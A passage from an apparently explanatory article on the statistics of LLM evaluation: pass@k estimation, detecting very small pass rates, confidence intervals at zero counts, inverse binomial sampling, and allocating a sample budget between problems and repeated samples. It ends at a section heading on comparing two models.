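# Sample Budgets and Measurement Resolution in the Evaluation of Language Models

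## What a pass rate is and how sampling measures it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Evaluators test it on problems with checkable answers (write a function, solve an equation, book a seat in a mock airline system) and count how many it gets right. The same model will often answer a problem correctly on one try and incorrectly on another, so evaluators draw several answers per problem. The more answers they draw, the rarer the successes they can detect. With a hundred answers per problem, they will struggle to distinguish an ability the model lacks from one it shows once in a thousand tries.

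### Why a problem has a rate and not a yes or no

Models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. An unlucky draw early on can make the whole answer go wrong. One complete answer is a *sample*, or attempt. When the model works as an agent, calling tools and changing files over many steps, one complete run counts as one sample, which evaluators also call a rollout.

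A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draws are. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a value near zero makes the model pick the most likely token almost every time, while a higher value gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a coding model with 679 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They found that the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt at each problem, and 0.8 when it had 100 attempts and needed only one to work, because more varied attempts make at least one success more likely.

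A measured success rate describes a model at particular settings, and evaluators cannot always choose those settings. OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6*, tells users to remove the temperature parameter whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells users to omit the parameter. Outside evaluators therefore measure these models at whatever randomness the developer has fixed.

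A *grader* then marks each sample as a pass or a fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, other models and humans. It describes code as fast, cheap and repeatable but brittle, models as able to grade open-ended answers but in need of checking against people, and people as accurate but slow and expensive. Large sample counts practically require an automatic grader. Chen and colleagues used code to grade their benchmark, HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A sample passes if its function passes all the tests for its problem. They preferred this to comparing the text with a reference solution because there are many ways to write a correct program. On BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

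A *false pass* is a sample that the grader marks correct although it did not solve the problem, through a lucky guess or a gap in the tests. Graders can also reject correct samples. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place. An error rate of one in a thousand hardly matters for a problem that the model solves half the time, but if the model solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts, the errors are as common as the successes.

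When samples are random and the grader is fixed, each problem has a *pass rate*, p, which is the probability that a single sample passes. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, a model that OpenAI trained further on public code, had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex can solve the third problem, but on average only 1 sample in 200 passes.

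### pass@k

If one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With ten attempts, the probability of solving the second of those Codex problems at least once rises from 0.17 to 0.84, and the probability for the third rises from 0.005 to about 0.05. With a hundred attempts, the probability for the third is 0.39.

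For a whole benchmark, pass@k is found by calculating this quantity for each problem and then averaging the results. Averaging the pass rates first can give a very different answer. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.288, 100 samples per problem would have solved nearly all of them. The actual figure is lower because some problems have pass rates of around 1% or less, and the single-sample average doesn't show how many.

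The formula assumes that attempts are independent draws with a fixed chance of success, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. It therefore doesn't apply when a model reflects on its last failure or repairs its code after reading an error message, or when an attacker adapts each prompt to the previous refusal. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but somebody still has to find the correct one. With 100 samples per problem, a version of Codex that Chen and colleagues had tuned on standalone functions produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems. When they selected one sample per problem without running the tests, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the figure was 44.5%.

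### Estimating pass@k from a finite number of samples

Nobody knows p in advance. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to draw k samples and note whether any of them passed, but that yields a single yes or no per problem and the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew more samples than they needed, n = 200 for values of k up to 100, counted the number c that passed, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

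where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no pass.

Suppose an evaluator draws ten samples, two of which pass, and wants to estimate the chance that at least one of five attempts passes. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten samples, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 7/9, or about 0.78.

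Putting the observed pass rate straight into the formula gives a "plug-in" estimate of pass@5 that is too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing five samples from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. With two passes in ten, the estimate is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67. If the true pass rate is 0.2, this is exactly the true pass@5, but ten samples will not produce two passes every time. Averaged over all possible counts of passes, weighted by their probability, the plug-in estimate is 0.59, while the estimate that counts groups is 0.67.

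The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value equals the true value. Any particular group of k samples fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all such groups, so the expected share of failing groups is also (1 − p)^k. Unbiasedness matters most for comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate remains biased even when n is more than five times k, so a laboratory could raise its model's score just by drawing more samples.

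This method requires n to be at least as large as k, since 50 samples can't form a group of 100. Evaluators who want to estimate the pass rate for more attempts than they have drawn must extrapolate, which requires assumptions about how pass rates vary across problems.

### Sample budget, resolution and zero counts

Sampling costs money and takes time, so every evaluation has a *sample budget*. The term can mean either the total number of samples the evaluator can draw or the number allotted to each problem. A total budget of 10,000 samples, split evenly over m = 100 problems, gives n = 100 samples per problem.

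Suppose the model's true pass rate on one of those problems is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of passes in 100 samples is 0.1, and the probability of seeing none is 0.999^100, or about 0.90. A *zero count* is a problem on which none of the samples passed. When this happens, the unbiased estimator returns zero for every k up to 100, even though the true pass@100 is nearly 10%.

The evaluator cannot tell this problem from one that the model would never solve. The *resolution* of a budget is the smallest pass rate that an evaluator using it can reliably tell from zero, which is about 1/n for a single problem. The term also applies to comparisons, where two models will look alike if their pass rates differ by less than the resolution.

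A zero count can also mean that the task is broken. Anthropic advises developers that this is the most likely cause when a frontier model scores 0% over many trials, and recommends keeping a reference solution that passes every grader to prove that the task can be done. This advice is sensible for a company that tests its own product on ordinary work. It applies poorly to problems chosen because they are at the edge of what models can do, and to tests for misconduct, where zero is the desired result. In those cases, a reference solution rules out a broken task, but the evaluator still faces the harder question of whether the rate is zero or just small.

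### Training compute and sampling compute

How many samples are affordable depends on the size of the model, and researchers measure both training and sampling in arithmetic operations. Running one token through a network with N parameters takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. It costs about twice as much again, because, as *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open coding model, explains, it must compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs. That makes 6N per token. A model that trains on D tokens therefore has a *training compute* of

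C ≈ 6ND,

and *sampling compute* is about 2N for each token that the model generates.

Both figures use an approximation from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that leaves out a term for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. That term grows with the length of the text. It is small while the text is short compared with twelve times the width of the network's layers, but a very long agent transcript can exceed that length, and 2N per token is then an underestimate.

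Training Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 2.16 × 10²² operations. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2.4 × 10¹³, so sampling about 900 million answers would take as much compute as training did. Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems would take about 0.14% of the training compute. However, evaluators rarely have a training run's budget, and they usually have many models to test. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested checkpoints of eight Pythia models and cut each of their two mathematics benchmarks to 128 problems because of the expense.

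### Who needs small pass rates

Small pass rates matter to two groups, and forecasters such as Schaeffer and colleagues are one of them. Forecasters want to predict what a model will do from the results of models trained with less compute, ideally before anyone trains it. Those models are weaker, so the early signs of an ability are pass rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted curves that relate the negative logarithm of a benchmark's pass@k to training compute. A model with no passes cannot be plotted on such a curve, because the logarithm of zero is not a finite number. If the true rate was 1 in 5,000, an evaluator who drew 100 samples probably saw no passes, so the forecast lost a data point at the low pass rates where it had the fewest.

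Low pass rates are also hard to measure in safety evaluations, where a "pass" is often something bad, such as a model complying with a dangerous request, and evaluators want the rate to be zero. Kazdan and colleagues note that some deployed systems have billions of interactions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million uses would occur about a thousand times in a billion, but an evaluation with a few thousand samples would probably record none. One person can also trigger a rare failure by trying repeatedly. If a prompt works once in a thousand tries and the tries are independent, someone who tries it a thousand times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

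Evidence on how small a rate evaluators can measure comes from statistical theory, experiments with thousands of samples per problem, and retrospective tests that compare estimates from small sample budgets with counts from large ones. The rest comes from methods for estimating rare events, the sample counts that evaluators of frontier models publish, and accounts of what samples cost.

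## The smallest pass rate that n samples can detect

The chance that n independent samples include at least one pass is pass@n, or 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the pass rate. This chance rises gradually, so there is no sharp line between detectable and undetectable pass rates. The smallest detectable rate depends on how high a chance of missing it the evaluator will accept.

### The chance of seeing at least one pass

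When p = 1/n, n samples contain one pass on average but often contain none. The probability of seeing no passes is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, unless n is very small. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, so the 0.005 pass rate Codex had on one HumanEval problem is exactly 1/n. If 0.005 is the true rate, more than a third of repeat evaluations with 200 samples would produce no passes on that problem.

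To see a pass 95% of the time, the evaluator needs (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a model passes a task with probability p, a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass takes about 3/p samples, because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 samples. Raising the chance to 99% takes about 4,600.

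### What a zero count rules out

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the true pass rate p when none of the n samples pass. If p were above 3/n, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 100 samples, the rule gives 3% and the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 2.95%. With ten samples, the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 25.9%, so the rule is conservative.

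The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound that is above the true pass rate. It is not the probability that p lies below 3/n, which also depends on how plausible different rates were before sampling. The bound also doesn't make rates just below it likely. With 100 samples, a problem the model can never solve and one it solves once in a million attempts produce the same bound of 3%.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of passes. Its upper end is the pass rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower end is the pass rate at which the observed count or a higher one would. If no samples pass, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, even though a lower end of 0 can't be too high. An evaluator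 could therefore report 100 failures in a row as "below 3.0%" or "below 3.6%", and readers need to know which convention the evaluator used.

A single pass shows that the pass rate isn't zero, if the grader is right, but it gives very little information about the rate's size. For one pass in 100 samples, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, so the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower bound.

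If an evaluator draws n samples on each of m problems and no sample passes, the rule of three also applies to the pooled total, so the average pass rate is below about 3/(nm). This holds even when the problems differ in difficulty. However, the bound applies only to the average, and one problem could still have a pass rate close to 3/n, which for 100 problems is 100 times the bound on the average. This matters in a safety evaluation because an attacker may need only one prompt that works.

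### Why ordinary error bars fail at a zero count

Most published error bars come from the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. If c of n samples pass, the estimated pass rate is p̂ = c/n, its standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. When c is zero, both p̂ and its standard error are zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though n failures don't prove that the model can never pass.

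Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this method for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They found error bars of zero width in real results, including those from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed results, fails in the same way, because redrawing from a list of failures only produces more failures. The normal interval also fails just above zero, where one, two or three passes in 100 give it a negative lower end.

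Bowyer and colleagues measured how often the intervals are wrong by simulating evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

That shortfall is much worse for small pass rates than in the simulations, where most accuracies were far from zero. If p is 0.001 and n is 100, about 90% of evaluations produce a zero count and an interval of zero width, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate less than 10% of the time. A few hundred samples don't fix this, because the approximation depends on the expected number of passes, np, and not on n alone. At p = 0.001, even 1,000 samples give a zero count 37% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a sample size above which the normal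 interval is safe, partly because it depends so much on the context.

They recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval uses the standard error implied by each candidate value of p instead of the one implied by the estimate. For no passes in 100, it runs from 0 to 3.7%. The Bayesian interval is computed from a prior under which all pass rates are equally likely. They prefer both to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider than necessary for most rates.

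That preference is doubtful for rates near the resolution limit. After one pass in 100 samples, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 0.18%. If the true rate is 0.17%, the interval misses it whenever any sample passes, which happens 16% of the time. After no passes in 100 samples, the Bayesian interval that cuts 2.5% from each tail runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, so it excludes zero and every rate below 1 in 4,000. This happens because the method starts by assuming that all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, which makes a rate below 1 in 4,000 very improbable before the evaluation begins. Bowyer and colleagues also tested Bayesian intervals made of the most probable values, which start at zero in this case. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least its stated coverage at every p, and that guarantee is worth the extra width when the claim is that a dangerous behaviour is rare.

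### Detecting a rate and measuring it

Seeing one pass shows that a rate is above zero. Estimating the rate takes many more. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by p gives the relative error,

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The relative error depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of passes. Three expected passes are enough to detect the rate 95% of the time, but the relative error is then 58%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 expected passes. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) makes the same point about counting blood cells, where a 10% error requires 100(1 − p) cells of the type in question. A count of 1,000 cells measures a type that makes up 20% of the blood to within 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than many purposes require. For a type that makes up 1%, the error is 0.31 points, and the result would not differ significantly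 from an estimate of 2%.

| Pass rate | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one pass | Samples for a standard error of 10% of the rate | Samples to come within 10% of the rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 900 | about 3,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 | about 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 | about 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 999,900 | about 3.8 million |

The last two columns differ because an estimate falls more than one standard error from the true rate about a third of the time. By the looser standard, measuring a small rate takes about 33 times as many samples as detecting it.

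An evaluator can have enough samples to see that two models both sometimes pass a problem, but too few to tell which is better. Suppose one model passes at a small rate p and the other at 2p. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about 24/p samples from each model. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, that is roughly 24,000 samples each, eight times the number needed to detect the weaker model's rate.

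### Why logarithms make zero counts worse

The difference between a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 and a pass rate of zero is negligible for many purposes, such as averaging pass rates over a benchmark. But forecasters who work with logarithms, as Schaeffer and colleagues do, can't ignore the difference.

van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, explain the problem with a slot machine. A player who loses the first 100 bets can infer that the chance of winning is probably below 1 in 100 or so, but not whether it is 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. This hardly affects the decision to stop playing, because all three are poor odds. But each step down by a factor of ten lowers the natural logarithm by 2.3, and the steps never end. Their own subject is fitting models of human and animal behaviour, where researchers estimate the probability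 that a simulation reproduces an observed response. The arithmetic is the same as for a pass rate.

The obvious estimate, ln(c/n), is minus infinity whenever c is zero. Since a zero count always has some probability, the average of the estimate is also minus infinity, however large n is. A common fix is to add one to both counts and use ln((c + 1)/(n + 1)). A zero count in 100 samples then gives an estimated rate of 1/101, which is about a thousand times too high if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. van Opheusden and colleagues found that the error depends on np: it is small when n is much larger than 1/p and grows without limit when n is much smaller. Replacing each zero with half a pass gave them very similar results.

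Leaving out the problems with zero passes doesn't help, because the remaining estimates are too high. If p is 0.0001 for every problem and n is 100, 99% of the problems would drop out, and each of the rest would have an estimated pass rate of at least 1%, a hundred times the true rate. Adding more problems doesn't help either, because random errors partly cancel when many estimates are summed, but biases in the same direction accumulate.

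With 100 samples, a forecaster could not distinguish models with true pass rates of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The measured curve would stay flat near zero until the true rate approached 1%, then bend upward. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that some apparently sudden gains in ability come from this kind of limited resolution.

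No formula can completely remove the bias in an estimate of ln(p) from a fixed number of samples. With n samples, the average value of any estimate based on the number of passes is a polynomial in p of degree n or lower. A polynomial stays finite as p approaches 0, while ln(p) falls to minus infinity, so the two can't agree for every p. The limit on the degree also explains why the unbiased estimator of pass@k needs at least k samples, because pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k.

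### Sampling until r passes occur

An evaluator who wants 10% precision needs about 100/p samples, but p is unknown. Haldane addressed the same problem in counting cells by fixing the number of successes in advance and letting the number of samples vary. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. The evaluator grades each sample as it arrives, stops at the r-th pass, and records K, the number of samples used. On average K is r/p, so easy problems need few samples and most of the budget goes to the hard ones.

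Hu and colleagues brought the method to language models under the name PassUntil, usually with r set to 1 or 2 to save computation. They estimate the pass rate as r/K, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed K most probable. This estimate is too high on average, and the bias is large when r is small.

Take r = 1 and p = 0.0001. Once in 10,000 evaluations, the first sample passes and the estimate is 1. That case alone adds 1 × 0.0001 to the average estimate, which is already the whole of p. A pass on the second sample is almost equally likely and adds about p/2, a pass on the third adds about p/3, and the contributions fade only when K approaches 1/p. The total is

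p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

which is 9.2 times the true rate at p = 0.0001, 4.7 times at p = 0.01 and 2.6 times at p = 0.1.

A typical single estimate is closer to the true rate than the average estimate is. At p = 0.0001, half of all evaluations would give a value below 1.44p, but rare early passes raise the average. The bias matters most when an evaluator averages over many problems, because one early pass on a very hard problem can outweigh the results on all the others. For r of 2 or more, the expected value is about r/(r − 1) times the true rate when p is small, so r = 2 gives about twice the true rate.

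The correction is simple. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that

(r − 1) / (K − 1)

is unbiased for r of 2 or more. One way to see why is to start from the first sample alone. Scored as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, it is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of p. Now suppose the evaluator knows r and K but has forgotten the order of the results. The last sample must have been a pass, since that is what ended the sampling. The other r − 1 passes are equally likely to be anywhere among the first K − 1 samples, so the chance that the first sample passed is (r − 1)/(K − 1). Replacing the first result with this probability keeps the average at p and removes most of the noise. If the second pass arrives on sample 5,001, the maximum-likelihood estimate is about 0.0004 and the unbiased one is 0.0002.

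This correction doesn't help when r = 1, because the only unbiased estimate is then 1 if the first sample passes and 0 otherwise, which ignores every later sample.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With r = 2 and p = 0.0001, its standard error is 2.9 times the rate itself. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) states that for r of 3 or more, the average squared relative error is below 1/(r − 2) for every value of p. Stopping at 102 passes therefore guarantees a root-mean-square relative error below 10%. A stricter guarantee requires more passes. A theorem in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) implies that 839 passes are enough for the share of passes to fall within 10% of the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

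Stopping at 102 passes takes 102/p samples on average, compared with about 100/p for a fixed budget chosen by someone who already knew p. Small rates still take many samples to measure, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess p first. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) points out that no fixed sample size can guarantee a given relative accuracy for all p when estimating the odds, p/(1 − p), which are almost equal to p when p is small.

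Inverse sampling also solves the problem with logarithms, and here a single pass is enough. If the first pass arrives on sample K, then

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

is an unbiased estimate of ln(p), and it equals 0 when K is 1. van Opheusden and colleagues show that its standard deviation never exceeds 1.28, however small p is. That corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in the rate, which is rough but usable on a chart that covers several powers of ten. Averaging repeated runs narrows it. For an evaluator who waits for r passes, the sum starts at 1/r instead of 1, and Mendo proves that the variance is below 1/(r − 1).

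A forecaster who takes the logarithm of 1/K for each problem overestimates log p by about 0.58 when p is small, which is a factor of 1.8 in the rate. If all the rates are small, this offset is nearly constant, so it shifts a fitted line upward without changing its slope much.

### What a cap does

Without a limit, an evaluator would sample forever on a problem that the model can't solve, so Hu and colleagues capped sampling at 10,000 samples per problem for HumanEval and 100,000 for their other tasks. The resolution is "infinite" only without such a cap. With a cap of L samples, a problem with pass rate p still has no passes with probability (1 − p)^L, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/L on p. If the pass rate is 1 in 100,000, for example, 100,000 samples will contain no passes about 37% of the time. On some tasks, the smallest models that Hu and colleagues tested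 reached the cap without a pass.

An evaluator who reaches the cap with c passes, where c is at least one but fewer than r, should record c/L, as for a fixed budget, rather than zero. Using c/L when the cap ends the sampling and (r − 1)/(K − 1) when the r-th pass does keeps the estimated pass rate unbiased, because both values are the chance that the first sample passed given how the sampling ended. The logarithm of the pass rate cannot be estimated without bias under a cap. Because a capped evaluation never draws more than L samples, the average of any estimate is again a polynomial in p, and the bias returns for rates well below 1/L.

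The cap also determines the maximum number of samples an evaluation can use. Every problem that the model never solves uses all L samples, so 20 such problems at a cap of 100,000 would take two million samples and yield an upper bound of 0.003% on each pass rate.

### Where the assumptions can fail

These formulas all assume that samples are independent draws with the same p. Separate requests to an unchanged model at fixed settings should nearly meet this assumption. But if a software fault reuses random seeds, so that 1,000 samples contain only 100 distinct runs repeated ten times each, zero passes support an upper bound of 3%, not 0.3%. One agent run can also change the next run's chance of passing by leaving behind files that the next run finds.

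Dependence between questions causes a similar problem when an evaluator pools results. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which several questions share a passage of text, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Only one of the intervals they compared, a Bayesian interval that modelled the groups, had the right coverage at every sample size.

The pass rate can also change. It applies to one model, one prompt and one group of settings, so 3,000 failures under those conditions put no limit on the rate after someone rewords the prompt or the developer updates the model. If p varies from day to day, samples all drawn in one afternoon give a bound only for that afternoon. Samples spread over many days would give a bound on the average, but the rate could still have been much higher on one of those days.

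Finally, the formulas apply to the pass rate the grader records, which includes false passes. Once false passes are as common as real ones, drawing more samples only makes the estimate of this combined rate more precise.

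## Dividing a budget between more problems and more samples

An evaluator who can draw 1,000 samples could test 1,000 problems once each or 100 problems ten times each. The better split depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate the benchmark average accurately, compare two models, or measure the pass rates of particular problems.

### Two sources of variance in a benchmark average

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of problems. The average score then varies for two reasons: another draw might have contained easier problems, and the model might have been luckier on the same ones. With m problems and n samples on each, the variance of the average is

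[Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/n] / m,

where p_i is the pass rate on problem i and E is an average over the population.

Var(p_i) is the between-problem variance, which measures how much pass rates differ across problems. It is zero if all problems are equally hard for the model, and largest if the model always passes some and always fails the rest. E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is the within-problem variance, which comes from randomness in sampling. It is largest when every pass rate is 0.5 and zero when every pass rate is 0 or 1. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the within-problem part, while adding problems reduces both.

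Miller works through the case where pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-problem variance is then 1/12 and the within-problem variance is 1/6. Compared with one sample per problem, two samples cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. For 100 problems, the standard error of the average is 5.0 percentage points with one sample each, 3.2 with ten and 2.9 with an unlimited number. Taking one sample on each of 1,000 problems uses as many samples as taking ten on each of 100, but lowers the standard error to 1.6 points.

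Treating ten answers to each of 100 problems as 1,000 independent results would also give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the true value. Treating related problems as independent understates the standard error too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 when ignoring it.

Lowering the temperature reduces the within-problem variance but can increase the between-problem variance. Miller shows this with true/false questions whose pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every pass rate becomes 0 or 1. The within-problem variance disappears, but the between-problem variance triples to 1/4, and extra samples can no longer reduce the total. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar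 trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from sampling at temperature 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. If the answer is a single token and the model's probabilities are available, an evaluator can read the pass rate directly from them instead of sampling.

### When the benchmark is the whole target

The between-problem variance drops out if the evaluator cares only about the problems in the benchmark and tests all of them. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. For an evaluator who tests m problems from a fixed set of M, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-problem variance by 1 − m/M, which reaches zero when m equals M.

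A standard error can differ by a factor of three depending on whether it applies to the same tasks or to a wider population of tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. Across all eight attempts, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten. Only the other 35 tasks, which it solved in some attempts but not others, showed any sampling variation. The standard error for a repeat session on the same tasks was 1.0 point. If the 128 tasks are treated as a sample from a wider population of coding work, the same results imply a standard error of about 3.0 points.

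Most benchmark scores are meant to indicate how a model would perform on problems outside the benchmark, so the wider error bar is usually the right one. The narrower one shows how much the score would change if someone ran the same test again.

### The best number of samples per problem

Suppose a new problem costs c0 to write and check, and a sample costs c1. A budget B pays for m = B/(c0 + n·c1) problems. Putting this into the variance formula and multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on n:

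n·c1·Var(p) / B and c0·E[p(1 − p)] / (n·B).

One grows with n because extra samples leave less money for problems. The other shrinks because sampling luck averages out. Their product does not depend on n, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

n* = √((c0/c1) · E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)).

When pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ratio of within-problem to between-problem variance is 2. If a problem costs as much as 50 samples, n* is √(50 × 2) = 10. The table shows what a budget worth 6,000 samples buys in that case.

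| Samples per problem | Problems | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 109 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 85 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 40 | 4.6 points |

The evaluator doesn't need to know n* precisely, since halving or doubling it raises the standard error by only about 3%.

If adding a problem uses none of the budget, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one sample per problem. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this limit for a different measurement with the same algebra. But a benchmark has a finite number of problems. In an analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. Its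 allocation method therefore adds questions first, then different wordings of the prompt once the questions run out.

The ratio of 2 is a textbook assumption, and the measured ratios are lower. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found 0.28 on code problems, which makes the best n about 4 when a problem costs as much as 50 samples. It concludes that repeated sampling becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 samples, which is where n* passes 1. But n must be a whole number, so a second sample per problem is better than extra problems only when a problem costs more than about 7 samples. The coding-agent tasks in *Contain, Conform, Compare* and the scientific ranking tasks in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) both imply a ratio of about 0.5, although the confidence interval for the ranking tasks runs from about 0.2 to 1.6.

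If pass rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters a and b, the ratio is exactly a + b. The even spread has a = b = 1, so its ratio is 2. Wang found that a beta distribution with a equal to the model's average score and b equal to one minus that score fitted many benchmarks well, which gives a ratio of 1. This distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1, so most problems are either easy or nearly impossible for the model.

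An evaluator can't learn the ratio from one sample per problem, because a failure on a problem the model can never solve looks the same as an unlucky failure on an easy one. A pilot with two or three samples on some problems is enough for a rough estimate. Observed pass rates vary partly by chance, so their variance overstates the between-problem variance unless the evaluator subtracts the sampling noise. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by estimating the equivalent variance for the difference between two models from five samples per problem. Without the correction, the typical error was 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems.

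### Small pass rates need the opposite split

The formula for n* minimises the error of an average, and an evaluator who follows it will usually draw too few samples to detect small pass rates. Adding problems doesn't help, because the resolution on each problem depends only on how many samples are drawn for it.

With a budget of 10,000 samples and pass rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, testing 10,000 problems once each gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points on the average pass rate and almost no information about any single problem. Testing 100 problems 100 times each raises the standard error to 2.9 points, but the model then has about a 95% chance of solving a problem with a 3% pass rate at least once.

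Measuring pass@k also calls for more samples per problem, because its unbiased estimator is noisy when the number of samples per problem, n, is close to k. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) drew 128 samples on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, and split them into 16 evaluations of eight samples per problem. Across the evaluations, pass@1 averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and pass@8 averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Pass@8 was noisier because eight samples give only one yes-or-no result per problem, while pass@1 averages all eight.

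The average and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10% pass rate on every problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But with 50 attempts per problem and a reliable checker, the first would solve over 99% of the problems and the second still only half.

Evaluators can also vary n from problem to problem. *Position* (2025) describes Neyman allocation, which sets each problem's share of the samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. This rule is right for estimating an average, but it would give a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 about 16 times as many samples as one with a pass rate of 0.001. To predict success over many attempts, evaluators need to sample the hard problems more heavily.

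### Comparing two models on the same problems

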